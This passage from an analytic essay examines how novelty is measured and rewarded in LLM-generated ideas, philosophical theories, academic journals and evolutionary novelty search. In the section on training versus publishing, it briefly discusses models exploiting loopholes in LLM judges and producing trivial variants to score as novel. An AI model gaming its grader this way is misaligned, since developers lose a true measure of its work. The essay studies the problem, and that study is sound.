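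Convergence also appears when an LLM labels the responses from their text, without embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the responses compared time to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, and neither team collected a usable set of human answers to the same prompts.

Studies of other tasks do have human baselines. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets, including business ideas and unusual uses for everyday objects, and finds LLM ideas significantly less diverse than human ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) likewise reports that separate LLM sessions tend to produce less varied ideas than separate people do. The sameness is therefore probably not just a product of the prompt,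 though some of the pooled data come from models as old as GPT-3.

Asking for originality has a mixed effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for more originality, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt more than tripled one embedding-based measure of variety and made the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the increase was not statistically significant. The LLM that sorted the responses also failed to classify about twice as many as before, so the true number is uncertain. A philosopher who used such a prompt could get essays that differ more as texts without getting many more theses.

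### How research ideas differ

The most direct comparison of research ideas is by Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They collected 11,683 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine LLMs the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini then classified every human and LLM idea by motivation and method, using seven categories for each. In a check on 150 papers, its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers.

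| | Human ideas | LLM ideas, range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Spread across motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Spread across methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The spread is 1 if the ideas divide equally among the seven categories and 0 if they all fall into one. Letting a model reason at length before answering made its ideas less varied. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas meant to connect separate work rose from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent when reasoning was switched on.

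Chen and colleagues also had an LLM reduce each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. For two of the models, the verb was "integrate" in 34 per cent of ideas, compared with 2 per cent for humans. "Replace" was the verb in 9 per cent of the human ideas and less than 1 per cent of the models'. They conclude that people more often change one specific part of an existing method, whereas the models combine popular techniques.

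The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human set had more sources of variety. Thousands of research teams wrote the papers, but a single model produced each set of LLM ideas. Pooling the models' ideas wouldn't remove the difference, though, because every model favoured connections at least 47 per cent of the time. The models were also prompted to find gaps "across" the papers, which may have encouraged connections, but Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts.

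A connection is not necessarily trivial. Effective justice came from one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human ones on automatic ratings of specificity. The result is about the range of ideas, not how good each one is, and it comes entirely from the sciences. If it also held in philosophy, LLM essays would more often propose to reconcile Kant with Hume than to show that one of Kant's premises is false.

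*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gives a clearer example of small changes to known methods. It introduces an archive where AI agents could post research papers and read earlier ones. One group of agents wrote 40 papers on prompting GPT-4o mini to solve more of a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy rose from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent. The agents gave their methods names such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2" and "Improved Progressive Confidence Cascade".

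Schmidgall and Moor inspected their system's papers and judged the better discoveries somewhat novel but mainly "perturbations of existing algorithms". The best method has the model work through a problem in several ways and combines the results by confidence, and the researchers list several published methods that do something similar. Three plagiarism detectors had flagged nothing in the abstracts of the most successful papers. The researchers' judgment was informal, so it doesn't show how often the system produces such variants, and its agents used models that are now old.

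The perturbations were still useful. When the agents could not read their earlier papers, accuracy stalled at about 74 per cent. Some of the eight-point gain may be luck, since it comes from the best of 40 methods. But the same method also raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 74.9 to 81.6 per cent. Small changes accumulated because the agents could test which ones to keep. Philosophers have no such test, so they may make many small changes to a theory without improving it.

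### Repairing the definition of knowledge

Human philosophers make small changes too. After Gettier's 1963 paper, many tried to save the definition of knowledge as justified true belief by adding a condition or replacing one. The table lists four attempts and how each handles the case of the woman who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

| Repair | Why she does not know the time | New problem |
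|---|---|---|
| The belief must not rest on a false assumption (Michael Clark, 1963) | She assumes that the clock is running | The barn |
| The fact must help to cause the belief (Alvin Goldman, 1967) | Its being three o'clock has no effect on the clock | The barn |
| No further truth may undermine her reasons (Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, 1969) | Learning that the clock had stopped would undermine them | The thief's mother |
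| She would not believe it if it were false (Robert Nozick, 1981) | At five past three she would still have believed it was three | The brain in a vat |

In the barn case, a man drives through a district full of painted barn fronts that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". The barn causes his belief and he doesn't seem to rely on a false assumption, but many philosophers deny that he knows it's a barn.

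In the thief case, you watch Tom steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has told people that Tom was far away and that his twin was in the library. She is lying, and there is no twin. The fact that she said this would undermine your reasons if you learned of it, but you seem to have known all along that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson refined their condition to exclude misleading evidence of this kind.

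A stranger consequence of Nozick's condition is that you can know you are standing without knowing that you aren't a brain in a vat, even though you can see that the first implies the second. If you were sitting down, you wouldn't believe you were standing, so you can know that you are. But if you were a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding you false experiences, you would still believe you weren't, so you don't know that you aren't. Nozick accepted this consequence, and many philosophers considered it a reason to reject his theory.

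Each of these repairs was a guess about what the woman at the clock lacks, and its failure was evidence against that guess. That makes them more than the trivial variants a critic might see, even though each is about one clause long and most philosophers eventually rejected it. We would learn nothing from the failure of a definition that requires her to hold the belief for one second, because there was never any reason to think that she lacked time.

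Small repairs can also show why a whole approach fails. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for refuting any definition of knowledge as true belief plus a further condition that a false belief can meet. She starts with a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck. She then changes the story so that unrelated good luck makes the belief true, while the person's reasons stay the same. The belief now fits the definition, but the person is right only by accident.

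For example, suppose knowledge requires a belief that comes from a reliable method, meaning one that is right 99 times in 100. A woman checks a clock that reliable on the one day it is wrong, when it runs an hour fast and reads three instead of two. Without her knowledge, the official time moved forward an hour that morning, and nobody adjusted the clock, so it really is three o'clock. Her belief comes from a reliable method, but it is true only because the clock's error and the missed adjustment cancelled out.

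According to this argument, adding another condition helps only if the condition guarantees truth, and then people will know very little. Some philosophers reply that a condition can rule out luck directly. Others, notably Timothy Williamson, stopped trying to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions, and used knowledge to explain other things, such as evidence.

The reply defends small repairs well, but only when somebody explains why they failed. Zagzebski's recipe doesn't depend on a list of failed definitions, so a philosopher could have found it in 1963. Still, three decades of similar failures gave people a reason to look for a general cause. An AI system could speed up this work by testing all 4,096 versions of the consciousness theory. If it found that the 1,024 versions that require neurons share a flaw, one essay about the flaw would be worth more than 1,024 essays that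 each present a new theory.

### A test for differences that matter

An author who presents a variant of a known view should name a question that the two views answer differently and say why that question matters. The table shows the results of this test for four variants.

| Variant | Question it answers differently | Why the question matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is justified true belief held for at least one second | Does she know the time half a second after seeing a working clock? | No reason |
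| Knowledge also requires that she could not easily have been wrong | Does she know the time from a stopped clock? | It shows whether knowledge can depend on luck |
| Consciousness takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.2 | Is a 0.25-second click conscious? | No reason without further evidence |
| Consciousness does not require neurons | Could a robot be in pain? | It affects how people should treat robots |

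A variant may lead to a different conclusion from the original theory only in unusual cases. The promise theory of personal identity, for example, differed from Locke's in its conclusions only when a community held amnesiacs to their old promises.

The author should not answer for the older view, because a model can misdescribe that view to create a contrast. A judge can instead put the question to someone who knows the older view and hasn't read the essay. If that person gives the answer that follows from the variant, the two views don't differ as the essay claims.

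A reason why a question matters is harder to check, because a language model can generate one for almost any question. It might write that the question of whether a half-second-old belief counts as knowledge matters to pilots, because they have to react quickly. The judge should ask what would change if the answer were the opposite. A pilot who sees a warning light should pull up either way, so the question doesn't matter to her. By contrast, if robots can be in pain, some ways of testing them may be cruel.

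The test can reject a variant too early. The 0.3-second theory fails it today but might pass after an experiment on clicks. Its author could publish the threshold as a prediction, together with the experiment that would support it, rather than as a new theory of consciousness.

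## The same pressure in academic publishing

Academics were under pressure to look original long before anyone trained a language model on a novelty score. Authors decide what to submit, editors and reviewers accept some of it, and authors then write more of the kind that was accepted. Universities also hire and promote largely on publications, so journals influence who stays in a field.

Hiring by number of papers can change a field even if none of its members change how they work. Suppose 10 per cent of philosophers write carelessly and each publishes twice as many papers as a careful colleague. If jobs are awarded in proportion to papers, and new philosophers work the way their teachers did, careless writers make up 18 per cent of the field after one generation, 31 per cent after two and 47 per cent after three.

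*Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* builds on a model of this type by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, which assumed that researchers could always publish a new positive result. Reviewers do reject some papers, but the later study calls the assumption probably reasonable because so many published findings have failed to replicate. However, *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed manuscripts that three elite medical journals had accepted or rejected, and concluded from their later popularity that the editors and reviewers had generally made good decisions.

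Whether publishing encourages manufactured novelty depends on what journals reward. The editors of *Implementation science* reject many studies without review because the contribution seems minor, but they regret a "dash for novelty" in which attempts to repeat earlier findings are undervalued. Other researchers complain that journals are too conservative. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of physics, as too far from reality.

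### Novel papers at 49 journals

Researchers usually see only published papers, so it is hard for them to tell what journals reject. For *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues obtained confidential review files from two publishers, covering 20,538 manuscripts at the life-science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 at 47 physics journals.

They measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of journals in a manuscript's references. Each pair of journals gets a score:

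score = (papers citing both journals − number expected by chance) / standard deviation of the chance number

To find the chance number, they shuffled the citations at random ten times while keeping each journal's total the same. Suppose 50 papers would cite both *Mind* and a certain surgery journal by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, but only 20 do. The pair scores −3, which is unusual. A paper that cites 20 journals has 190 pairs. Its novelty depends on roughly the 19th most unusual pair, and its conventionality on the middle one. A paper can therefore rank high on both if most of its pairs are ordinary and a few are unusual.

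This measures which literatures an author brings together, whatever the paper claims. The authorship theory of personal identity would look novel if its author cited journals of literary theory alongside philosophy journals. Gettier's paper cites only books, so it has no journal pairs and would get no score.

The journals accepted 32 per cent of the manuscripts in the sample. After adjusting for differences such as the number of authors and references, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The advantage came mainly from editors, who sent more of the novel manuscripts out for review and then accepted more of them, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. At *Cell*, the gap in acceptance after equally enthusiastic reviews was 18 percentage points. Reviewers showed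 no strong preference either way, though at the physics journals they slightly favoured novelty.

Conventionality mattered more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had a 19.9-point advantage over the least conventional, although the pattern was reversed at *Cell*. At most of these journals, the safest manuscript thus added a few unusual combinations to a mostly familiar set. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, an earlier version of the study, found no systematic preference for or against novelty at the less prestigious of its two life-science journals, so the reward for novelty may vary a great deal between journals.

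The main weakness is that many rejected manuscripts are missing, including about half of those rejected by *Cell*. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually calculated novelty from a paper's published version, so they had to leave out most rejected manuscripts that they could not trace to another journal. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 30 of each. If researchers can trace 50 of the ordinary rejections but only 35 of the novel ones, the acceptance rates will appear to be 38 per cent for ordinary manuscripts (30 out of 80) and 46 per cent for novel ones (30 out of 65), even though the true rate is 30 per cent for both.

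The researchers also had the original manuscripts for some *Cell* submissions. The novelty of these manuscripts correlated at 0.75 with that of the published versions and also predicted acceptance. This is good evidence that changes during review did not create the result, but weaker evidence about rejected papers that were never published anywhere.

### Evidence of a penalty

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, came to a much less favourable conclusion about journals. They examined research articles from 2001 in all disciplines and counted a pair of journals only if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both. They gave a new pair more weight if the two journals were rarely cited alongside the same third journals:

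novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals' citation patterns)

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's 2016 working paper illustrates this with a 2004 article about putting a slicing machine inside an electron microscope to photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The article cites 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, and all nine joined journals with very little in common, which gave the article a novelty score of 8.99. That score put it in the top 1 per cent of its field, but it didn't reach the top 1 per cent of biology papers for citations until 2012.

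Such delays were typical. Of the articles studied in the working paper, 89 per cent had no new pairs. Compared with those, the most novel 1 per cent had 40 per cent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent after 14 years, but were less likely to be there in the first two years. They were also more likely to end up among the least cited.

The most novel articles appeared in journals with impact factors about 18 per cent lower than those of the journals that published comparable articles. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. An editor who wants to raise it therefore has a reason to reject work that readers will take four years to appreciate.

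This penalty appeared only after Wang and colleagues adjusted for field, number of references and similar differences. In the raw data, novel articles were in journals with higher impact factors. Several of their findings also did not hold for the social sciences and humanities, which they attribute to the database's poor coverage of those fields.

### How both findings can be true

Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the same journal, whereas Wang and colleagues compared where published papers ended up. Researchers with unusual papers may submit them to less prestigious journals. Suppose researchers write 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers, and send 10 of the novel ones and 40 of the ordinary ones to the leading journal. If it accepts 2 of the novel papers and 6 of the ordinary ones, its acceptance rate is higher for novel papers (20 per cent against 15), but it publishes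 three times as many ordinary ones. Neither study recorded where researchers would have liked to publish.

The two measures also identify different papers as novel. Most of the manuscripts in Teplitskiy's top fifth would probably have no new pairs by Wang's definition, so journals could welcome moderate novelty and resist the extreme kind. Teplitskiy and colleagues also adjusted for how many different journals a manuscript cites, because citing many journals can produce unusual pairs automatically. They found that editors and reviewers tended to rate this kind of breadth lower. Wang's score rises with breadth, so part of the penalty for novelty may be a penalty for spreading across many fields.

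Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) summarises a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel papers took longer to get through journals. A researcher whose contract ends next summer may therefore prefer a safer paper, even if the bolder one would eventually be accepted.

How reviewers respond to novelty also seems to depend on the stage of the work. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to very novel research proposals. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom have a model that explains why the same people might reject a novel proposal and accept a novel paper. A finding can change people's minds only if they doubted it beforehand, and a finished paper has results to overcome that doubt, which a grant applicant doesn't have yet.

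A philosophy paper has to persuade by argument rather than by results. Gettier's cases persuaded readers who had believed the definition he attacked. But a referee who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise, which is harder to do with a measurement. Novel philosophy may therefore fare worse in review than novel biology, though neither study tests this directly.

### Abstracts that call their findings new

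Authors can also respond to a demand for novelty by changing their wording. *On the quest for novelty in ecology* (Ottaviani, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) searched 52,236 abstracts published in 17 ecology journals between 1997 and 2017. It looked for nine novelty terms, including "new", "novel", "innovative" and "groundbreaking", and seven confirmatory terms, such as "confirm" and "replicated".

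The share of abstracts with at least one novelty term rose from about 10 to about 20 per cent, while the share with a confirmatory term stayed at about 3 per cent. Novelty terms became more common in every journal except *Austral Ecology*. Papers that used them were cited more on average and appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Confirmatory terms were not linked to citations or impact factor. About 65 per cent of the journals now mention novelty in their instructions to authors.

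The rise extends beyond ecology. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, cites a count showing that positive words such as "novel" and "unprecedented" became almost ten times as common in the medical database PubMed between 1974 and 2015. Nearly all of this increase happened before language models could write a passable abstract.

There are at least three explanations for the rise. Scientists may be finding more new things, they may be exaggerating, or, as Basu suggests, the standard for calling something novel may have slipped, much as an A grade has become easier to get. Each would produce the same curve. Ottaviani and colleagues lean towards exaggeration, because major discoveries in ecology come only a few times a year or a decade. But a word count includes "new leaves" along with "new theory", and an ecologist who writes "new data" is usually telling the truth. "Replicate"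 is ambiguous too, since ecologists also use it for repeated plots within one experiment.

The link between novelty terms and citations is also ambiguous, because the terms may attract readers, or authors with something important to report may use them more often. The same ambiguity applies to the slightly higher scores ChatGPT gave British abstracts with novelty phrases. To find out whether ecology has become more original, researchers could give specialists plain summaries of old and recent papers, without dates or novelty terms, and ask what each paper added to earlier work.

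An author can also make a paper look new by leaving out earlier work on the same topic. *Recent meta-analyses neglect previous systematic reviews and meta-analyses about the same topic* concerns medical papers that pool the results of many studies. It suggests that authors may omit earlier papers with the same result, consciously or not, to create "novelty value" for reviewers. That motive is a hypothesis, and an author may simply have searched badly. Either way, a reviewer who relies on the paper's account of earlier work will overrate its novelty.

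### Predictive power instead of novelty

Editors who rejected a paper by the geneticist Barak Cohen told him that its main novelty was its ability to predict drug sensitivity. They turned it down because the reviewers doubted that the predictions would hold more generally, which in their view made the paper less novel. In *How should novelty be valued in science?* (2017), Cohen argues that the editors were asking for the wrong thing.

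He starts with Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, two philosophers whom scientists like to quote and who didn't value novelty for its own sake. Popper thought scientists should keep testing a hypothesis however many tests it had survived. Kuhn thought they should keep working within a shared framework until its failures piled up.

Cohen then argues that science already rewards novelty enough. The first person to establish a result gets most of the credit, which is why Newton and Leibniz fought over calculus. Scientists also check results they want to build on, so an author in a hurry has a reason to be careful. Cohen fears that an additional reward for novelty would upset this balance. People would publish too soon, and their rivals would waste time building on mistakes. Researchers would also scatter in search of something different, leaving too few on any one approach to make it succeed.

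Cohen would reward models that make reliable and precise predictions, whether or not they involve anything new. One of his examples was protein folding. In 2017, biologists understood the forces that fold a protein but couldn't generally predict its shape. Three years later, the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes nearly as accurately as laboratories could measure them, without a new theory of the forces. This was an enormous advance by Cohen's standard, and would have been even if the method had been old.

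Predictive power is also hard to fake by the methods used to fake novelty. A renamed model makes the same predictions as the original, a trivial variant makes nearly the same ones, and a contrarian model usually makes wrong ones. However, Cohen has no measurements showing that the emphasis on novelty has slowed biology.

Some evidence suggests that prestigious journals accept less proof for surprising results. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* reports that in a set of psychology studies, more surprising findings appeared in journals with slightly higher impact factors. Surprising findings need stronger evidence, but across several datasets the strength of a paper's evidence was either unrelated to its journal's impact factor or lower at higher-impact journals.

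The closest thing philosophy has to predictive power may be how well a theory handles cases its author didn't have in mind. Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge, for example, dealt well with the stopped clock in 1967. In 1976, Goldman himself published the barn case, which he credited to Carl Ginet and which counted against his theory.

A journal could set up such tests deliberately. Someone who hadn't read the essay would write ten new cases, the author would state what the theory implies about each, and the editor would compare these answers with other philosophers' judgments. Renaming a theory wouldn't improve the match, and neither would requiring a belief to last one second, unless one of the cases involved a very brief belief.

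But this would measure agreement with philosophers, who may be wrong. A theory of justice tested on the judgments of eighteenth-century slaveholders would have lost marks for condemning slavery. The test is therefore safer for theories that try to describe a concept, such as knowledge, than for theories that try to reform people's views.

Another option is to reward sound argument and ignore importance. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) recommends this for science, with the journal *PLoS ONE* as a model. Under its proposal, publishing would be trivially easy and readers would judge a paper's value afterwards. A philosophy referee could check that the conclusion follows, that the author answers the best objection and that earlier defenders get credit. An author would then have no reason to hide that Locke had already defended the view. But a language model could write a sound, properly credited essay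 on each of the 4,096 versions of the consciousness theory, and somebody would still have to choose which ones to read.

### Bold or cautious philosophy?

Philosophers disagree about whether their journals push them toward novelty or away from it. In *Novelty*, an essay in *The Philosopher*, Emmalon Davis (2022) says that novelty has become a "litmus test" for the value of a contribution. Researchers read a great deal to find something to say that nobody has said before.

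She separates two meanings of novelty. A discovery is the first contribution of its kind, and an ingenious contribution shows inventiveness. Someone can make a pointless discovery, or have an ingenious idea that others had before. Rewarding discovery encourages pointless discoveries, because it is easy to be first if the question is narrow enough. It also produces so many papers that overworked evaluators rely on what seems familiar. Authors respond by tying their ideas to established frameworks, so a demand for novelty can entrench old views.

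Daily Nous' *How Risk-Averse is Academic Philosophy?* quotes an editorial in which John Symons complains that the field is too cautious. He says that before the 2008 financial crisis, a young American philosopher could build a career by picking a narrow, fashionable topic and satisfying the few specialists who worked on it. He thinks the incentives still favour modest projects, but that philosophy does better when people risk overreaching a little.

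Readers of the blog were divided. Neil Levy thought the complaint greatly exaggerated and said philosophy had become much more varied in 20 years. Jason Brennan listed provocative claims that he knew philosophers could publish in leading places, such as the claim that people probably have a duty not to vote. He added that criticism of public reason theory is hard to publish because the theory's supporters referee the papers and reject them all. (Public reason theory holds that laws need a justification all reasonable citizens could accept.) Another commenter replied that Brennan's examples suited book publishers better than journals. Richard Chappell largely agreed with Symons, and described referees who recommend a boring paper because they can't find an objection.

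Emmalon Davis and Symons could both be right. Journals won't consider a paper unless it contains something new, and the safest way to meet that requirement is to offer a trivial variant of a theory the referees already know. The pattern resembles the one at the science journals Teplitskiy studied, where papers with a little novelty in a conventional setting did best.

Provocative papers can survive alongside cautious ones because they earn a different reward, attention. A commenter called Prof L pointed out that defending something implausible makes people indignant, so they write replies and cite the paper. An author who already has a permanent job can accept repeated rejections in pursuit of that attention.

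Requiring two referees to agree could also cause a shortage of bold papers. Suppose each referee has a 70 per cent chance of approving a cautious paper, while a bold paper divides referees and only half approve it. If a journal needs both to approve, the cautious paper succeeds 49 per cent of the time and the bold one 25 per cent. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for such disagreement in the sciences and found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. Philosophers might disagree more, since they have fewer shared standards of proof.

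All of this rests on personal impressions, and Levy himself noted that risk-taking is hard to measure. A philosophy journal could start to gather better evidence by giving researchers its accepted and rejected submissions, with names removed, and having specialists describe what each paper adds.

Emmalon Davis suggests circulating work widely to find out whether it is new, instead of requiring proof of novelty before anyone can read it. Basu is more sympathetic to journals as filters, since nobody could read everything. She thinks the trouble began when universities started using publications to decide careers, and she compares the result to websites that repeat popular search terms to climb Google's rankings.

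### How training differs from publishing

The most obvious difference is that models in training get feedback much faster than academics do. At *Cell*, the median time from submission to publication was one year. A philosopher who submits three papers a year for 30 years receives about 90 verdicts. A single training run in Lyu and colleagues' study of judges' loopholes involved about 80,000 graded answers. Those were short answers to maths problems, and essays would take longer to write and grade, but a model could still receive 90 verdicts on essays in a small part of one run.

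Slow feedback gives people time to notice a problem. If a round of hiring takes ten years, the careless writers in the first example need 30 years to go from a tenth of the field to nearly half. By then critics will have written about the decline, and some editors will have changed their policies. A training run can go through three rounds before anyone has read a sample of the essays.

The number of submissions matters as well. An author normally sends a paper to one journal at a time, and every rejection delays it by months, so she can't submit 200 versions in the hope that a referee overrates one. Basu argues that low acceptance rates and luck in reviewing already make it rational to submit as many papers as possible. AI-written drafts, which take little effort to produce, would make that strategy much easier.

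Human authors also face a changing set of judges. Studies have repeatedly found low agreement between reviewers of the same work. This is unfair to authors, but it makes one reviewer's weakness hard to exploit, because a phrase that impresses one referee may irritate the next. In training, the same LLM judge often grades every answer, so a trick that works once will probably work again.

Concern for their reputation restrains authors in a way that has no direct equivalent in AI training. A philosopher who presents Locke's theory as her own risks a review that points this out, so she has a reason to look for predecessors even when the referees won't. But reputation can also distort judgments of novelty. Emmalon Davis observes that high-status philosophers are more likely to get credit for a discovery, whoever made it first.

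A person who publishes a model's essay under her own name has the same reason to check it. But the model's training depends only on the score the essay gets at the time. If a reader finds the thesis in Locke a year later, training will already have made the model more likely to write similar essays. The developer can penalise such essays in the next training run, but only if the people who design the reward hear about what the reader found.

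## When rewarding novelty works

The strongest case for rewarding novelty comes from evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of them, and uses the best-scoring ones as parents for the next round. Novelty search scores candidates by how differently they behave from earlier ones, rather than by how close they come to a goal. It has solved problems on which goal-directed search nearly always failed.

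### The algorithm

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot senses nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Run each robot and describe its behaviour. In the maze, the description is simply the place where the robot ends up.
2. Measure how far that place is from where other robots ended. These include the current population and an archive, which is a permanent record of robots that were highly novel when they appeared.
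3. Average the distances to the k nearest of them.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the highest-scoring robots and repeat until one reaches the goal.

The score in step 3 is

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on.

Suppose k is 2 and three earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Robot A ends at (1, 1), which is 1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. Robot B ends at (4, 4). Its two nearest neighbours are both 5 away, so its novelty is 5 and it becomes a parent. If B enters the archive and a later robot also ends at (4, 4), that robot's distances are 0 and 5, and it scores only 2.5. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances in this experiment, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

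If the goal is at (2, 1), behind a wall, A is 1 away from it and B is about 3.6 away, so goal-directed search would breed from A. Novelty search breeds from B, because it uses the goal only as a stopping condition.

The algorithm compares what robots do, not how their networks are built. If two networks differ in every connection but steer their robots into the same corner of the maze, they get the same score. Embedding distance, by contrast, compares texts, so renaming or rewording a theory can raise it.

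### How a goal can mislead

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary method with parents chosen by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

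In the hard maze, a dead end leads close to the goal. A robot stuck there scores high, while a robot that starts down the right path must first move away from the goal, so its score drops. Goal-directed search therefore keeps breeding from the robots in the dead end, and does no better than chance. Researchers call such a problem deceptive. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers together, because pulling them apart tightens it.

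*Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2019) describes the mistake as confusing the objective with the objective function. The objective is for a robot to reach the goal, but its straight-line distance from the goal is a bad guide to how much of the route remains. Novelty search avoids this familiar problem with proxies by dropping the distance measure.

Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so it favours their method. They also tried a task that other researchers had long used, making a two-legged robot walk as far as it can in 15 seconds. Early robots fall over, and rewarding distance favours the ones that fall furthest. Once novelty search has found a few ways to fall, a robot can only do something new by staying upright for longer. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, compared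 with 2.88 metres and 6.8 metres for robots selected for distance.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) ran a broader test in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They randomly generated 360 mazes, with shortest routes between 10 and 100 steps long, and ran each method ten times on each maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other methods. But its success rate also fell as the mazes got harder, and none of the methods reliably solved many mazes with routes longer than 80 steps.

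Philosophy may have dead ends of this kind. Suppose someone scores definitions of knowledge by how many of 20 test cases they get right. A definition with several patches might get 17 right. Timothy Williamson's proposal to stop trying to define knowledge would get no points, because it offers no definition to test. Breeding new definitions from the highest scorers would produce more patches.

### Stepping stones

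In novelty search, a novel robot is useful mainly because its descendants may solve the maze. Most of the robots that the method rewards can't solve it themselves. Best-of-n selection produces no descendants, so someone who picks the most novel of 200 essays and publishes it is treating an intermediate step as the final result.

Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like, shows that a stepping stone may look little like what it leads to. Users could continue from each other's pictures, and they eventually produced recognisable cars, butterflies and skulls. The close ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else. One skull took 74 generations. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) reports that 20 automated attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to recreate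 it when it was the goal. But the users chose pictures that appealed to them, so this is evidence against fixed goals rather than for rewarding novelty alone.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, found that novelty search also tends to select candidates whose altered copies behave in many different ways, even after the search has reached the edges of the space of possible behaviours. A philosophical thesis can also lead to many different ideas, as Gettier's cases led to dozens of theories that he didn't propose. But a judge who reads one essay can't see the later work it will lead to.

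### When the outer wall is missing

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze cut novelty search's success rate from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100, not significantly better than goal-directed search's 2 in 100. A robot could now drive out into an empty field and, by turning slightly, end somewhere no robot had been. This earned it a high novelty score even if it had learned nothing about the maze. With the walls in place, a robot had to learn to avoid obstacles before it could reach a new place.

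If robots can reach an area 100 times the size of the maze and the search spreads evenly over it, only about one robot in 100 will end up inside the maze.

The choice of behaviour description also matters. Doncieux and colleagues point out that the direction a robot faces at the end would be a bad description, because a robot could score well by turning on the spot. Describing a philosophy essay by its vocabulary would have the same weakness.

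Descriptions can be quite coarse, however. Lehman and Stanley divided the hard maze into a grid and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Even with only 16 squares, which gave the worst result, novelty search usually succeeded, though it took about three times as many robots. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze then count as the same if they are equally far from the goal, which can hide the stepping stones.

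The evidence about detailed descriptions is mixed. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position at 200 moments (400 numbers) and saw no significant loss of performance. They think this worked because their method starts with simple networks and adds connections gradually, so chaotic behaviour tends to come late. A language model doesn't have to start simple, since it can write an elaborate essay at once. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) warn in *BR-NS* that distance becomes less informative as descriptions get longer, because the nearest and furthest neighbours often end up almost equally far away. They add that a search can go round in circles if its archive is too small, because places no longer in the archive count as new again.

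Even when novelty search succeeds, Sipper and colleagues note, it doesn't reward a robot for staying at the goal. Lehman and Stanley say the search could go on producing robots that end in slightly different places in the maze. These trivial variants would each count as new by the measure but would not interest a person watching.

### A minimal criterion

One repair is to require every candidate to pass a test before its novelty counts. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* calls this a minimal criterion and takes the idea from nature. Every organism has to survive long enough to reproduce, but oaks, eels and bacteria do so in very different ways. In the maze without an outer wall, the criterion could be finishing inside the maze. Robots that drive off into the field would then have no offspring, however novel they were.

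The criterion has to be easy enough for some early candidates to pass. If only robots that reached the goal could reproduce, the search would have nothing to breed from until a robot had already solved the task.

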